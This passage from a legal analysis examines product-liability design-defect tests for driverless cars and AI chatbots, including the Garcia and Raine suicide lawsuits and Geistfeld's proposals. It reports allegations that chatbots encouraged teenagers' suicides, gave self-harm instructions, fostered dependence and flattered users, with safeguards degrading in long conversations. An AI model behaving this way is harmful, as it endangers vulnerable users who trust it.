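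With a trained system, the plaintiff's experts may also have to examine software that the maker regards as a trade secret. *Barker* shifts much of this expense to the maker, but a plaintiff who does not rebut the maker's experts will often lose, so some of the expense remains. In any state, a case over a minor injury may cost more to bring than it is worth.

### Is it enough to be safer than a human driver?

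In *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, Marchant and Lindor (2012) predicted that makers would defend an autonomous car by arguing that it was better than a conventional one, and that this defence would usually fail. They expected the argument to focus instead on whether the maker "could have tweaked" its technology.

 

Their evidence came from older products. In the 1990s, plaintiffs sued General Motors over pickups whose fuel tanks sat outside the frame, where a side impact could ignite them. General Motors replied that the trucks were safer overall than most vehicles on the road. That argument largely failed to persuade juries, and one awarded $101 million in punitive damages. Makers of all-terrain vehicles have often been unable to present such comparisons, because courts generally exclude evidence that snowmobiles and motorcycles are more dangerous.

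Courts have sometimes accepted arguments based on overall safety. Vladeck cites *Connelly v. Hyundai Motor Co* (2003), in which a federal appeals court held that a jury could reasonably clear an overly aggressive airbag system because it saved many more lives than it took. The same feature produced both the benefit and the danger. That reasoning fits a driving system better than a truck with a badly placed tank, at least when nobody can make the system safer in one situation without making it more dangerous in another. Marchant and Lindor accept that such a trade-off would make the maker's case much stronger.

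Their most pessimistic claim is too strong. They argue that makers will almost always lose when jurors compare two slightly different versions of the software, because a small improvement costs so little compared with a life. But jurors should weigh everything the patch would do across the fleet against everything it would cost. In the example, a patch that causes 12 injuries is a bad one, however cheap it looks compared with the plaintiff's injury, and a maker with good test data can show that.

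Hindsight is a more serious problem. Before a crash, engineers could make a very large number of small improvements. Afterwards, the plaintiff's expert can pick the one that would have prevented it, and *Barker* expressly allows jurors to use hindsight. Counting the cost of finding the improvement, as well as installing it, would correct some of the unfairness, but jurors who have met the injured person may still find it hard to imagine not knowing what to look for.

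In 2017 Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed a way to avoid this second-guessing. Since one operating system drives the whole fleet, he argued, courts should judge the system by the fleet's performance and not by the details of one crash. A maker would satisfy its duty of reasonably safe design if testing before sale showed that the fully functioning fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It would also have to warn buyers of the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing the car's annual insurance premium. Makers would remain liable for other problems, including hardware malfunctions and programming errors.

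Geistfeld's rule suits opaque software because it relies on what people can measure. In the worked example, the fleet would pass because it has 80 injuries and the limit is 100. But the maker would then have no liability for leaving out the patch, even though the patch is worth $5 million. An average can also hide places where the cars are worse than people, such as streets with many cyclists. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* describes a stricter standard for licensing automated vehicles, which the road safety group Families for Safe Streets proposed in June 2026. The vehicles would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse than them in any environment. The example fleet would fail because its 80 injuries exceed the limit of 20.

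Geistfeld based his proposal on rules that most states share and acknowledged that other states might reach different results. California, which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, could well be one of them. Fleet safety would be strong evidence there, but it is hard to see how a judge could follow *Barker* and still keep the patch from the jury.

### When a person shares the driving

Robertson is more optimistic about manufacturers' prospects than Marchant and Lindor. She thinks a court would be unlikely to find a design defect in a driver-assistance system that is significantly safer overall than a conventional car, although its warnings might still be inadequate. She quotes an industry observer's example in which 90 per cent of drivers supervise the system well and become 50 per cent safer, while 10 per cent use it badly and become twice as dangerous. If conventional driving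 has a risk of 100, the average risk with the system is 65.

That is a large improvement, but the same arithmetic also helps the plaintiff. If a camera locked the careless drivers out and they went back to driving normally, the average would fall to 55. The plaintiff can make this argument without explaining what the software did, and other manufacturers already fit such a camera. The argument is consistent with Robertson's advice that courts judge the driver and the car as one system, including people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine does most of the work.

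Robertson also describes cases that the tests may not cover. Walter Huang died when his Tesla steered out of its lane and into a concrete barrier at 71 miles per hour. The software plainly failed, but she thinks there may have been no better design at the time. If so, the injured person or the family could bear the loss.

### Should makers pay without a defect?

Vladeck thinks ordinary product liability law can handle most driverless-car crashes, but that a few will have no traceable cause. In those cases, he would have courts treat the accident itself as proof of a defect, even against compelling evidence that there was none. The companies that designed and built the car would share the cost, an arrangement he calls "court-compelled insurance".

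Vladeck's exception goes further than the existing malfunction rule, which covers failures of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. It is also hard to apply to trained systems, because investigators may trace a crash to the driving model within hours and never learn why the model acted as it did. The exception could cover most software-caused crashes if that counts as untraceable, and almost none if it doesn't.

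Abraham and Rabin would replace the inquiry with "Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility", under which manufacturers would pay for injuries arising out of the operation of highly automated vehicles, without proof of a defect. They see nothing conceptually new in applying design-defect law to automated cars, but they expect the technical disputes to strain it badly. The scheme would start only when highly automated vehicles made up about a quarter of all vehicles on the road, a figure they offer as a placeholder. They think it would be unfair to put automated cars under a different system while there are only a few of them.

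The worked example shows the appeal of making a manufacturer pay for every injury. Without the patch, it would pay $80 million per 100 million miles. With the patch, it would pay $73 million for injuries and $2 million for the patch, so it would install the patch without a jury verdict. If the patch caused 12 injuries, the total would rise to $84 million and the manufacturer would leave it out. The manufacturer therefore has a financial reason to find out how many injuries the patch causes, and no one has to explain a crash in court.

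The objection is that makers would pay for far more crashes than they do now. Robertson cites between 5,000 and 12,000 resolved negligence claims against drivers each year since 2000, compared with 50 to 200 product liability cases against car makers. Marchant and Lindor feared that even the ordinary shift of liability from drivers to makers would discourage companies from developing safer cars, and that buyers would not pay enough extra for safety to make up the difference. The fear is reasonable, but if automated cars cause 80 injuries where human drivers caused 200, there is much less harm to pay for, and makers can recover some of what they pay by raising prices.

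Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection, that holding businesses strictly liable for harm caused by the AI they supply might make products safer and still leave people worse off. Many scholars favor strict liability because opacity makes defects so hard to prove. Geistfeld replies that many injured people already have health insurance or other cover. A maker's liability insurance would often pay for the same losses again, and the public would fund the duplication through higher prices. People would be worse off if the extra insurance cost more than the added safety was worth.

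Geistfeld's objection is a good reason not to treat opacity alone as enough to justify strict liability, but the case for strict liability is stronger where it would prevent many injuries or where victims have little insurance. The objection also has less force against *Barker*'s burden shift, which eases the problem of proof without making the manufacturer pay for every injury.

Others still favour strict liability for some uses of AI. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue sketches a federal compensation scheme modelled on workers' compensation, which would pay fixed benefits and replace ordinary lawsuits for the injuries it covers. Logue would keep existing fault-based and fiduciary duties for much financial and legal AI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also vary the rule, arguing that negligence, product liability, strict liability and legislation should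 each govern different uses and kinds of harm.

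## Which test fits chatbots and other AI software?

*Barker*'s two tests apply only to products. A car is clearly a product, but a chatbot is software that delivers words, and a court might treat it as a service. The injured person would then generally have to prove negligence instead.

### Garcia and the line between design and words

Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. His mental health declined and he later killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech.

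In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway let the product liability claims proceed. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, for example when families blamed violent video games for killings. But Conway could also draw on a Florida ruling about Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. The claim in that case arose from how the app worked, not from any idea it expressed.

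Garcia's complaint objected both to the app's content (sexual conversations and remarks about suicide) and to its design (the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of an option to exclude indecent material). The court treated the app as a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

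Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reported, and said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis of that issue "cursory" on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, so the court never decided whether the design was defective.

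The line between design and words is clear for an age check but less clear for flattery, because a company can train a model to agree with people, and users see that design choice only in the model's sentences. The distinction probably works best when the plaintiff complains of a tendency across many conversations rather than one offensive message.

### Sharkey's case for calling AI a product

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, would put less weight on the form that information takes. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) describes how a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom guide strictly liable to readers who fell ill. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. Someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom,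 and Sharkey doubts that strict liability should depend on whether the system's output was more like the book or the chart.

Sharkey would ask instead whether the reasons for product liability apply. Strict liability developed alongside mass production, and ChatGPT is mass-produced in the relevant sense because the same underlying code serves everyone, so one flaw can hurt huge numbers of people. A model trained on a single law firm's documents to imitate its work looks more like a service. Sharkey also compares AI with medicines, whose side effects may emerge only after a large and varied population takes them. The prospect of lawsuits gives makers a reason to keep looking for such effects, which is especially useful when the technology is opaque. She would combine this liability with safety review before release, and suggests that courts could place liability on whoever can prevent the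 harm most cheaply.

These are good reasons to let the claims into court, but they don't settle which test should apply. Sharkey considers the consumer-expectations test harder to justify for design defects than for manufacturing defects. Her argument about information also favours the risk-utility test, because a trial under that test brings out evidence about alternatives. A jury applying the consumer-expectations test might need little more than the transcript.

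California's trial courts have not agreed on the threshold question of whether software is a product. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that social media platforms were not products, though she let negligence claims proceed. According to Sharkey, the court reasoned that users experienced the common algorithm differently and so had different expectations of it. A federal court in California, handling similar claims, examined the platforms feature by feature and treated some features as products. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a San Diego judge tentatively ruled that alleging Uber's app was a product was enough for the case to continue. The judge also noted that written trial court rulings have no value as precedent.

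Kuhl's reasoning could be a problem for chatbot plaintiffs even if they meet the threshold, because no two people have the same conversation with a chatbot. But people also take different journeys in the same model of car, and they only need to share an expectation about minimum safety.

### The claims in Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued its maker, OpenAI, in San Francisco that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, was defective under both of California's design-defect tests.

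Under the consumer-expectations test, the parents argue that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a child's trusted confidant and then encourage the child's suicide and give instructions for it. They also argue that a consumer would not expect safety features to "degrade" in normal use. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long conversations.

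For the risk-utility test, the complaint identifies specific design defects. OpenAI's instructions told the model to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they intended. Its software cut off requests for copyrighted text but not conversations about suicide. Features such as a memory of personal details and expressions of empathy encouraged dependence. The parents' main alternative design is OpenAI's own earlier rule, which told the model to refuse self-harm content outright. OpenAI would struggle to argue that this design is infeasible, because it has already used it.

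OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Under *Barker*, the plaintiff must prove causation whichever test applies, so this defence could matter more than the choice of test.

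The parents of Zane Shamblin also plead both tests and propose alternatives such as real escalation to human help in a crisis (McGuireWoods, 2025). In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought *Raine* and 11 other suits together over the Raine family's opposition (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco County Superior Court, 2026). His order also halted challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more suits filed in October should join them. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, but mainly over false claims of safety and the collection of children's data.

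As of early December 2026, no California court is known to have applied *Barker* or *Soule* to a chatbot. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, but Hagens Berman, a law firm reporting on the case, describes a dispute about whether the federal court should wait for a state case. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* said the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

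### One model, many uses

A car has one main use, but the same chatbot helps with homework and writes software, and the Raine complaint quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that teenagers use it "as a therapist, a life coach". The consumer-expectations test covers any reasonably foreseeable use, so OpenAI could not avoid it merely by saying that ChatGPT is not a therapist. Expectations are much firmer for some uses than for others, though. Almost any juror knows that a confidant should not encourage a child to die, but few know how cautiously a program should answer an adult's question about combining two medicines. *Soule* would probably require the risk-utility test for the medicine question.

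Under that test, it is unclear which benefits count, because people use chatbots in so many ways. The lawyers who asked for the coordination order cited OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If jurors weighed all of ChatGPT's benefits to those users against one death, OpenAI would nearly always win. *Barker*'s factors suggest a narrower comparison, between the disputed feature and its alternative. Help with algebra would then not count as a benefit, because ending a dangerous conversation about suicide doesn't affect it.

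Chatbots also usually choose their words partly by chance, so two people who type the same request can receive different answers. A bad transcript shows that the model can fail but not how often it does. The measured failure rate depends on the test. According to the Raine complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on one self-harm measure when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but 73.5 per cent in longer conversations. Because everyone uses the same model, its tendency to give bad answers is part of the design, and a bad answer produced by chance is not a manufacturing defect.

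Chance also complicates causation. Suppose engineers replay a harmful exchange 100 times with each model, and the original gives the dangerous answer 20 times while a patched model gives it four times. The patch eliminates 16 of every 20 dangerous answers, so it would probably have eliminated this one. The plaintiff has to show that reduction, because the patched model's 96 safe replays aren't enough on their own when the original model was safe in 80. If the patch had lowered the count only to 15, it would have eliminated a quarter of the dangerous answers, and the plaintiff would need better evidence. A conversation lasting months is even harder to replay, because a different answer in the first week would have changed what the user wrote in the second.

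Fixing one behaviour in a chatbot can make another worse, as it can in a car. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to protect people with mental health problems, and that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without them. A flat refusal to discuss suicide might also turn away a worried parent, or someone in distress who has nobody else to talk to. These drawbacks count under *Barker*'s fifth factor. OpenAI can measure them better than any family can, which is a good reason to keep the burden of proof on the maker here as well.

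Developers may respond that design-defect analysis fits AI badly because nobody can trace an output to a particular piece of programming, an argument that National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) anticipates. As with cars, this argument is much weaker when the proposed alternative, such as an age check or an automatic cut-off, works outside the model.

### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

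Mark Geistfeld, who proposed judging driverless cars by fleet safety, worries that the law could punish companies for adding safeguards at all. The ALI Adviser, a blog about the American Law Institute's projects, introduced his argument in July 2026. He starts with the Third Restatement, which defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design. He explains that nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from such defects, so the Restatement also treats a malfunction as a departure from what the maker evidently intended.

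This works for an airbag, which the maker intends to inflate when sensors register certain physical triggers. If it inflates as specified and a passenger is still hurt, the airbag has not malfunctioned, because it did what the maker intended. The passenger would have to show that the design itself was defective.

But developers typically state an AI safeguard as a goal, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so they intend the safe result itself. Every crash or harmful answer departs from that intention and therefore counts as a malfunction. The developer is then strictly liable, even if it was careful and could not have avoided the failure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

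Suppose two chatbots receive the same dangerous requests. One has no filter and gives 100 harmful answers. The other has a filter that stops 90 of them. If a malfunction means a filter failing to stop a harmful answer, the filtered chatbot has malfunctioned ten times and the unfiltered one never has. The malfunction rule would therefore treat the safer product more harshly, although the maker of the unfiltered chatbot might still lose under the risk-utility test.

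The problem arises only if courts take the goal literally. Engineers who add a filter know it will miss some harmful answers, and a court could reasonably find that the maker intended to block most of them, not all, in which case one miss would prove little. The problem is also smaller in California, where the test in *Soule* is based on commonly accepted minimum safety, not on the maker's intentions.

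Geistfeld proposes returning to the Second Restatement. He argues that its strict liability rule rested on a kind of warranty, imposed by tort law, that a product would not malfunction in ways that frustrated consumers' expectations. Under that standard, a failed safeguard would make a system defective only if the system was more dangerous than consumers expected after an adequate warning of its inherent dangers. People who know that a filter is imperfect do not expect it to catch everything, so a single failure would no longer be enough to show a defect.

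### Can a warning lower the standard?

*Barker* rejected a standard that excused dangerous products because people expected little of them. If a company warned, prominently and truthfully, that its chatbot often encouraged suicidal teenagers, consumers would expect that behavior, and the chatbot might pass under Geistfeld's standard alone. Publishing the warning could also be cheaper than fixing the chatbot. California's risk-utility test avoids this problem because it requires a product's benefits to outweigh even its well-known dangers. Geistfeld's standard therefore seems safer as one of two tests than as the only one.

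A disclaimer that merely refuses responsibility should make no difference. Geistfeld distinguishes the warranty he has in mind from a contractual one, which a seller can disclaim. A notice that describes a danger, however, can change what people expect, so its adequacy matters a great deal. A line telling users that a chatbot can make mistakes might prepare them for a wrong date in a history essay, but it would not prepare them for safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on. Terms of service that hardly anyone reads are also unlikely to change the "commonly accepted" assumptions that *Soule* protects, particularly when the users are children.

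### New rules in America and Europe

Geistfeld is also the Reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI* (Geistfeld 2025), a casebook with more than 50 review problems on AI-related harm, notes that courts are only starting to address whether software is a product or a service. The ALI Adviser's listing for the project includes articles on opacity, AI agents and foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build other systems on. These articles express individual views, not rules the institute has adopted.

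In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 requires member states to apply new liability rules to products marketed after 9 December 2026. The rules expressly cover software, which largely removes the threshold question in *Garcia*. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because the standard is what a person is entitled to expect, it is harder for a maker to benefit from low expectations. Under the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causation, a claimant who shows that the defect or causal link is likely can benefit from a presumption, which the maker may rebut. The preamble's examples of such complexity include having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. *Barker* is more favorable to claimants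 in one respect, since it shifts the burden without first requiring proof that a defect is likely. But the European presumption can also cover causation, which the injured person must prove under *Barker*.
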